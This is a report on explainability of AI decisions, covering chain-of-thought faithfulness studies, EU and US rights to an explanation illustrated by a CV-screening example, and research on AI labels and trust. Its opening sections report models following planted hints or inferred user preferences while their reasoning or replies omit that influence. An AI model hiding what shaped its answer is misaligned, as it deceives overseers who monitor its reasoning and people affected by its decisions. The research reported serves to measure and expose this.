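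Young found higher rates. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models acknowledged the hint 70 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 per cent, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

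The choice of judge can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model. Young also used a method that accepted any chain of thought containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall rate under this method was 83 per cent. For the professor hint, the rate was 97 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under the single judge. A chain of thought can name the professor and then present the answer as an independent conclusion, which would pass a search for key phrases but not a stricter judge.

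The type of hint also affected the results. The models acknowledged a hint from an illicitly obtained answer key 79 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 36 per cent of the time. The second hint is closer to what happens in recruitment. If the prompt includes a score from an earlier round, that score could move the new one closer to it without appearing in the reasons.

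The applicant usually sees only the final reply. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought and 29 per cent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a reply may omit it because it is short. Either way, a test of the chain of thought shows little about the reply.

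### Newer models and subtler influences

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The study replaced the exam questions with opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of what the user wanted to hear. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm side when the prompt lacked that evidence.

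To meet their standard, the chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer. A mention such as "the user seems conservative" was not enough. They also varied how the evidence was presented. It appeared in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as email search results, and either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw messages.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model, but the main pattern held.

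A low rate matters less if a model rarely follows the preference, so Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all answers that followed the preference without the chain of thought recording that decision. If half of a model's answers follow the preference, and its chain of thought records the decision in 60 per cent of those, this share is 20 per cent. It was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool. A screening tool that searches a recruiter's email might therefore find that the recruiter dislikes career gaps, give a candidate a low score because of one, and state other reasons.

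Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Longer reasoning reduced silent adoption in GPT-OSS but had no detectable effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

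### What other tests can find

A planted hint reveals only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three kinds in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and each needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches an answer first and then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint | The answer follows the hint, but the text never mentions it |
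| Writing more text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or cut the text | The model's performance does not change as the words would suggest |
| The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning | The model's performance drops |

The middle case is possible because a model does more computation for each token it writes, whatever the token means. If a researcher puts a mistake into step 3 of a calculation and the model still gives the right answer, step 3 as written probably did not produce that answer. But the model might have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, so one such result is weak evidence.

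No leading developer publishes a full set of these tests, according to Davies and Bearman's review of disclosures up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic's recent system cards include scores for unfaithful thinking, which still show some, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's chain of thought is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. The companies measure faithfulness in different ways, so nobody can use these results to rank their models.

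Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests suit language models. Many tests remove the words that an explanation lists and check whether the answer changes, as Bakumenko and colleagues suggest. But removing even a comma can change a language model's answer, and a model may still judge a review to be positive after a researcher removes every positive word. If an explanation attributes a score to the forklift licence, but the score stays the same without it, the explanation may be false, or the model may have inferred a licence from the job title "forklift driver". Repeated runs and several kinds of change would help to distinguish these possibilities.

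### Explanations that predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from testing whether they help predict a model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hints become less useful as models improve, because better models stop falling for them. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation.

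The researchers measured how much the explanation improved the accuracy of predictions, as a share of the possible improvement. If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a score of 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. That counts against the view that self-explanations are only plausible stories, since any capable model could write those.

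About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations made predictions worse, leading all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For the largest models, the share was around 7 per cent. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

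Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it predicts the model's behaviour. Their test, like ISO and IEC's measure of behavioural accuracy, can pass an explanation that gives the wrong cause. The explanation "carry the 1" would score very well, although the model added 36 and 59 by another method. Their results therefore show only that self-explanations often describe a pattern in a model's decisions.

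### When a simpler explanation must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. A simple explanation that matched everything the model computes could replace the model, so if a company still needs the model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

Suppose the company explains its language model with the rule "applicants with a licence and three years' experience get an interview", and the rule matches the model's decision for 380 of 400 applicants. The company can compare the rule with the decisions to find the 20 applicants for whom the explanation is wrong, but it cannot tell how many of the 380 matching decisions the model made for some other reason.

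Rudin concludes that important decisions should rely on models that people can read. This is good advice for a screening tool if a short set of rules performs about as well, because the company then does not need an approximate explanation. It does not help with the rejection email, since nobody knows how to write readable rules that produce fluent text on any subject.

The argument succeeds only against explanations presented as complete accounts of a model or of the reasons for a decision. A simple statement about a complex model can be true despite what it omits, as long as it is not presented as complete. For example, "With a forklift licence, this CV would have scored 72 on average" leaves out nearly everything about the model and may still be true.

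Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations in science. Oh compares them to simplified scientific models, which deliberately leave things out but still let researchers learn something true within stated limits. Oh also draws a comparison with human experts. Studies have found that the reasons experts give later often differ from what they attended to, yet people rely on their judgement because it has proved reliable.

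The comparison with experts supports a weaker conclusion than Oh wants. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust the next diagnosis, but not the doctor's account of how they reached it, and the studies Oh cites suggest caution about such accounts. Likewise, an accurate screening tool may deserve some trust even if its explanations deserve none.

The comparison with scientific models is stronger, but Oh attaches conditions to it. Researchers must have access to the model, and the explanation must do better than chance, which many popular methods failed to do in a 2024 study by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues. The explanation's limits must also be explicit, and researchers must test what it suggests. If an attribution method links a protein to a disease, for example, they can run an experiment to check the link. The finding may then be useful even if the method described the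 model badly, because the researchers wanted to learn about the disease.

The applicant wants to learn about the decision. Only a test of the tool can show whether a missing licence lowered the score; an experiment on the outside world cannot. Because generative models raise problems of their own, Oh also leaves them out of the defence. A company could still meet the same conditions for a narrow claim about a score, but the chatbot's paragraph of reasons usually meets none of them.

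### Why explainability cannot stand in for interpretability

Atakishiyev and colleagues describe explainability as relevant when a model is too complex for people to interpret directly. An explanation of such a model is a claim that needs evidence from outside the explanation, so it does not by itself replace the missing interpretability. The evidence needed depends on the claim.

| Claim | How to check it |
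|---|---|
| "The job requires a forklift licence" | Read the advertisement |
| "With a licence, this CV would have scored 72 on average" | Change the CV and run the tool repeatedly |
| "The licence earned 0.45 of the score" | Repeat the calculation with the same deletions and number of runs |
| "The tool looked for a licence first, then compared experience" | Trace the model's internals and intervene on them |

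Only the claim about the tool's internal steps requires interpretability. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones, which examine internal structures. They use "explanation" for both. They argue that behavioural explanations, such as what would have changed the result, usually serve the people affected by a decision better, while developers often need mechanistic ones.

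An explanation can predict a model's outputs on familiar inputs without describing how the model produces them, and then fail on an unfamiliar input. Suppose a tool for scoring job applicants gives experience as the reason for its scores, but actually counts the number of jobs on each CV. Most applicants with more experience have also held more jobs, so the explanations would predict their scores well. But someone who had spent 15 years in one warehouse would get a low score, and the company could not have foreseen this from the earlier explanations. A tester who thought of trying such a CV could find the fault without looking inside the model. Interpretability methods might reveal it without anyone having to think of the CV first, although current methods could easily miss it.

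A company that rents a closed model can tell an applicant what the job required and, if it has tested a change to the CV, how that change would have affected the score. It has no basis for telling the applicant what process inside the model produced the score.

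## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A company that rents an AI model may be unable to follow what happens inside it, but European law can still require the company to explain a rejection. This duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal information, which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.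 Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles create a right to an explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not, because the word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble and not in Article 22's list of safeguards. They read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, which a company could describe before it had decided anything. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that a general description often would not.

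### The €10 phone contract

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in favour of a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the decision.

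A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should have told CK. The expert's answer included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

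The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation is therefore legally required to be both faithful to the process used and understandable.

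A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it is not concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far different data would have changed CK's result. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it also had to explain how it reached the real one.

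Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to their personal data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it.

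This arrangement resembles graded access for auditors and has a similar weakness, since CK would have to take an official's word for whatever she could not see. But the arrangement may matter less often than companies fear, because they do not owe anyone the full algorithm and a good explanation will often contain no secret that needs protecting.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

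The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count tools that score, rank or shortlist job candidates as high-risk, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. A company cannot change this by adding a human reviewer, because the guidelines state that the classification depends on what a system is for, regardless of human involvement.

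This is also why Article 86 can reach further than the GDPR. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that the article covers in principle any use of a system that is capable of substantially influencing the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The Act's preamble is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the member states' position had contained anything like it.

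Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited. It will probably matter most when a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the GDPR right does not apply. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

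Article 13 applies at an earlier stage and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". "Interpret" here means making sense of a result such as 61, which is closer to NIST's usage than to that of researchers who study a model's internals. Providers comply partly through instructions for use, which cover topics including accuracy and known risks. The recruiting company is the provider of its own tool, so its recruiters are the ones who need those instructions.

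The 2026 amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed much of this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new text, under which Article 13 applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rule that makes recruitment tools high-risk, so Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The European Commission likewise treats the high-risk classification and the "corresponding obligations" as postponed together.

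Some tools may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that never changed its 2026 tool could therefore refuse Article 86 explanations indefinitely, although one that switched to a new model every few months would have trouble claiming that its tool was unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The GDPR already applies, regardless of the tool's age.

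### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must generally send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors it actually considered or scored.

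The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so nobody has to argue about what "solely automated" means. Applicants also receive the notice without asking for it, whereas CK had to ask and then go to court. But CK can learn which data the agency used and how the procedure worked, and Article 22 can give people in her position a human review, which Regulation B does not. The American rule also covers only credit, so it doesn't help someone rejected for a warehouse job.

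### Three versions of the applicant's case

What the rejected applicant can demand in the EU depends on what the company did with the model.

| What the model did | Under the GDPR, now | Under Article 86, probably from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised CVs for a recruiter, who decided | A copy of the applicant's data, including the summary, and correction of mistakes | Nothing if the tool is exempt; otherwise an explanation if the decision was based on the summary |
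| Ranked applicants, and a recruiter followed the ranking | The same, plus an explanation and human reconsideration if the recruiter relied heavily on the ranking | An explanation where the GDPR gives none |
| Rejected the applicant without review | The same data, an explanation and human reconsideration; also a challenge to the automation itself | Little extra |

The AI Act exempts some minor tasks, such as turning unstructured text into structured data, an example given by the law firm Freshfields. A tool that summarises CVs does not qualify if it profiles people, which includes evaluating how they are likely to perform at work. For example, "may struggle in a busy warehouse" is profiling, while "No licence found" only extracts a fact. The European Commission also denies the exemption to preparatory functions whose output materially influences an individual case. Even a purely factual summary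 might therefore not qualify, because a recruiter who reads it instead of the CV will be influenced by whatever it omits.

The provider is the first to judge whether its tool is exempt. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a deployer cannot avoid explaining a decision by claiming that it used a high-risk tool only for a minor task. This protects the applicant less here, because the company is both provider and deployer and could declare the tool exempt from the start. Authorities can overrule the declaration and fine a provider that misclassified its tool to avoid the rules.

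The ranking is the hardest case under the GDPR because a recruiter was involved, so the decision was arguably not "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By analogy, the ranking is the decision if the recruiter just invites the top five, though SCHUFA and its customers were separate organisations, while here one company both ranks the applicants and chooses whom to invite. But Wendehorst and Dorffner note that human involvement has long counted only if the person has the training and authority to depart from the machine's suggestion, and a recruiter who never opened the applicant's CV cannot have considered departing from it.

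If the recruiter read every CV and moved two people up the list, the applicant's GDPR claim is much weaker, and they would need to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The applicant cannot tell from the rejection email whether this happened, but the company can if its records show who opened each file.

The preamble gives rejection without any review as an example of an automated decision. The company would have to show that one of the three exceptions applied. It might argue that several hundred applications made automation necessary, but people could have read them, though slowly. Consent is also doubtful, since an applicant may fear being rejected for refusing. If no exception applied, the decision was unlawful, however well the company explained it.

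### An adequate answer and an inadequate one

Suppose the recruiter followed the ranking and the applicant asks for an explanation. The company normally has one month to reply. These are the main points of two possible replies, with invented figures.

| Point | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | "We use AI to support our recruiters" | "Software scored all 400 applications. A recruiter interviewed the top five and did not open your CV" |
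| Data | "The information you provided" | "We used your CV. Our record shows two years in a warehouse and no forklift licence" |
| Criteria | "A range of factors, weighted equally" | "We instructed the software to look for a forklift licence, warehouse experience and a reference" |
| Result | "Other candidates were a closer match" | "You scored 61. The fifth-placed applicant scored 70" |
| What would have changed it | "More relevant experience" | "With a licence, your application scored 72 on average. With another year's experience, it scored 64" |
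| Next step | "This decision is final" | "Tell us if our record is wrong. A recruiter who has not seen your score will read your application" |

The inadequate reply describes a method without connecting it to the result, which was also Dun & Bradstreet's mistake. It doesn't mention that nobody read the CV. Its advice is also misleading, because the applicant would still have been six points short with another year's experience.

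The adequate reply would probably satisfy the CJEU's test because it identifies the data, describes the procedure and shows which changes would have led to a different decision. If the software had missed the applicant's counterbalance truck certificate, the applicant could spot the error in the second row, see from the fifth that it was probably why they didn't get an interview, and use the sixth to have it corrected.

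The company could instead send the applicant the full prompt and a file of the model's weights, but the applicant could not understand them. A paragraph of reasons written by the chatbot would be easier to understand, but the company could not show that it faithfully described how the decision was made.

### An account of the decision, without a readable model

The company could write the adequate reply without understanding the model's internals. It needed to know what it fed into the model, what came out, how the output changed when the input changed, and what the recruiter did next. Articles 13 and 86 are similar in that they require usable outputs and an account of the system's role. A readable model would not be enough, because a company with a complicated but fully documented formula would still have to explain it in plain words.

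On a stricter reading of the ruling, the procedure "actually applied" would include the steps inside the model, which the company cannot describe. Since complexity is no excuse, the company would have to stop using language models for such decisions, as Robbins and Rudin would advise anyway. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data makes this reading less likely, because that kind of explanation leaves out the internal steps. But the suggestion concerned a credit score calculated with a formula, and a national court might require more from a company whose model nobody can interpret.

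### What an employer can offer instead of the model's reasons

A model's stated reasons often omit something that changed its answer, so an employer that passes them on risks giving a false explanation. The employer can still meet its duties with evidence from other sources, provided it collects most of that evidence before anyone complains.

Criteria fixed in advance are the easiest to provide, but the model may not have followed them. If the model only extracted facts and a short formula did the ranking, the stated criteria would match the actual ranking process much more closely. The GDPR duties would remain because the ranking would still be automated, but the company could describe the ranking procedure truthfully and in full.

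The company also needs to log the text and instructions the model received, the model's version, the facts it extracted and every score. Without these records, if the company has since changed models, it may be unable to establish in March what happened in January. A log would also expose the kind of mismatch that CK found. However, it cannot show why a particular CV produced a particular score, and the GDPR allows the company to keep the personal data in it only for as long as necessary.

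Tests with altered applications give the best evidence about what mattered, if the company repeats them. Suppose the same CV's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the company runs the original and the altered version once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √2, or about 2 points, so the 3-point gain from another year's experience could easily be chance. With 20 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2 ÷ √20, or about 0.4 points, so the 3-point gain and the 11-point gain from the licence are both almost certainly real.

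Tests on one applicant's file are unlikely to show whether a foreign-sounding name lowers scores, but the AI Act offers an indirect way to get that evidence. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system when its documentation is not enough to determine whether anyone broke the law.

Human reconsideration is the only one of these measures that can change the outcome. The recruiter needs the authority to offer an interview and should read the application without seeing the score, since people tend to make less effort when they have an accurate tool to rely on. The recruiter can then give reasons for the new decision, though these will not explain the old one. The company should keep one of its five interview places open until the first challenges have come in. Otherwise, the recruiter may agree that the applicant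 deserved an interview but have none to offer.

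## Understanding: what people take from labels, documents and explanations

A company can send a rejected applicant a truthful letter in plain words and still not know whether the applicant understood it. To find out, somebody has to test what readers can do with the information.

### Ways to measure understanding

The easiest measure of understanding is recall. A researcher shows people a notice, takes it away and asks what it said. But an applicant may remember that software scored the application without realising that nobody opened the CV.

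A harder test of understanding is whether people can predict what a system will do. A recruiter who understands the screening tool should be able to guess how it will score a CV with a career gap, though a correct guess can still rest on a mistaken idea of how the tool works. Mayne and colleagues used other language models to make the predictions in their tests, so people might not do as well with the same explanations.

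Researchers can also ask people to spot a system's errors. But if two of ten scores are wrong, a recruiter who distrusts them all will catch both errors and also throw out eight good scores. The most useful measure is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Max Schemmer and colleagues that measures these two behaviors separately.

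People can feel informed without being well informed. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values. Thirteen of them ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, although the AI's predictions matched their questionnaire answers only moderately well.

An explanation can increase trust while making decisions worse. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. People follow correct advice 95 per cent of the time and wrong advice 70 per cent of the time. They always find the right answer themselves when they reject wrong advice, and always get the case wrong when they reject correct advice. The developer then adds a persuasive explanation, and the two rates rise to 99 and 90 per cent.

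| Out of 100 cases | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 79.2 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81.2 |
| Advice followed, right or wrong | 90 | 97.2 |

People now make slightly worse decisions and catch a third as many errors. The change would still look like a success in a survey of trust, because they follow the AI in 97.2 cases instead of 90.

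The result depends on how accurate the AI is. With the explanation, people follow right advice 4 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often, so their score falls unless right advice is at least five times as common as wrong advice. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the same explanation would raise the score from about 91.8 to 94.6, although people would be no better at recognising a mistake. An explanation that helped them recognise mistakes would widen the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice. If they still followed right advice 95 per cent of the time but wrong advice only 40 per cent of the time, they would score 88 with the original AI.

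### Labels on images, text and video

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe misleading AI images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Labels lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

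The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or like the post.

Those experiments used only misleading images, so they could not show how labels affect people's judgements of true posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. People correctly rejected false claims paired with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 per cent when it was not.

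That small benefit had two side effects. Compared with people who saw no labels, those who saw labels on some posts were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers conclude that people took a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

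Explaining what the label means may not prevent the mistake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on credibility warnings in which items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers had explained the labelling policy to participants. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on AI labels for news headlines that found no such effect, so the effect may depend on the medium.

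People like labels more than these results justify. In the same survey, 75.7 per cent of those who had seen labels wanted them on real social media platforms. Their reports of what they had seen were unreliable. In the group with no labelling errors, 67.3 per cent said they had noticed AI images without a label, though the question may have prompted that answer.

A label on a text article can make people doubt it without changing their view of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A label naming ChatGPT as the author lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller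 among people who had first read a short text about generative AI, so the effect may weaken as people get used to the technology.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author label. Of those given a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the AI label had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share the message.

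The experiment cannot rule out a small effect from the label. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label ran from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label could have removed nearly a fifth of the persuasion. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound authoritative. Persuasion despite the label is not necessarily a failure, because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and an argument's quality does not depend on who wrote it.

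A fake confession is different because it is not evidence of guilt. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people. In two of them, a local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake.

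| Share who judged the person guilty because of the video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession obscured by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Second experiment | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Third experiment | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half the people who read it still relied on the video. Among participants who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake, between 45 and 54 per cent still relied on it. They would have passed a recall test but did not use what they knew. The groups were small, with 34 to 75 people receiving the specific warning in each experiment. The characters were also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task may explain part of the result. For instance, some participants may have assumed that the story was about a guilty official.

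### Does lost trust count against disclosure?

People who disclose using AI also risk being trusted less themselves. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in *The transparency dilemma*, across tasks ranging from communication to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, their 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants consistently showed this loss of trust.

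Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), disclosure made people's conduct seem less typical, committed and authentic, which lowered trust.

A drop in trust after disclosure may be justified, so it isn't by itself a reason to withhold the information. Someone who isn't told about AI may assume that a person did all the work, and any trust based on that assumption is misplaced. An applicant who thinks a recruiter read the CV will probably trust the company more than one who knows that software ranked it. If nobody opened the CV, the second applicant's lower trust is more accurate, and the notice has served its purpose. *From AI labels to trust*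 (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, similarly argues that disclosure may appropriately reduce confidence.

The penalty counts against a disclosure if it falls on people or content that deserve trust. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare cases, as they do with reliance, and see whether trust falls further where less of it is deserved. Höltervennhoff and colleagues made this comparison for labels on images and found that the labels reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. A bare statement that somebody "used AI" is likely to have the same problem, because it covers both a recruiter who had AI correct the spelling in an email and one who let AI choose whom to interview. A sentence describing what the software and the person each did would give readers a better basis for judging, though it might not remove the penalty.

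The trust penalty for disclosure also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, even though they lose more trust if they are exposed. Suppose people lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 15 by being exposed. The expected loss from hiding is then 15 times the chance of exposure, which is less than 10 whenever that chance is below two in three. If disclosure is voluntary, honest people therefore lose trust that most of those who hide their use keep. This is an argument for compulsory, enforced disclosure where recipients have a strong claim to know. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

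### Documents that few users have heard of

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people on what they want to know about generative AI and what they can find out. The sample consisted of 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
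| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Average gap for 13 features, in the text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap for 13 features, in the figure | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |

The gaps measure unmet demand. Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of respondents who said their AI tool had the feature. For example, if a group gave a feature an average rating of 4.6, or 90 out of 100, and 40 per cent said their tool had it, the gap would be 50. The averages in the text and the figure differ slightly, but the order of the groups is the same.

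Confidence indicators, which show a system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, had one of the largest gaps in all three groups. Demand for other features depended on the stakes. When the chatbot's answer was about the magnetic North Pole, 12 per cent of end-users put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44 per cent when it was about a headache that had lasted for hours.

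Only 13 to 15 per cent of end-users and builders prioritised knowing that AI was involved, compared with about a third of policymakers. The respondents were thinking about tools they already knew to be AI, so this does not show that notices are unimportant for people such as a job applicant who has no idea that software scored their CV.

The sample does not represent AI users in general. About a third of respondents lived in the United States and another third in South Africa. The researchers found 290 people through Prolific, a platform for paid surveys, and 110 through their professional networks. The main text says most builders came from Prolific, but the appendix says most came from the researchers' networks. The discrepancy matters because the researchers' contacts are probably more likely than other developers to know about model cards.

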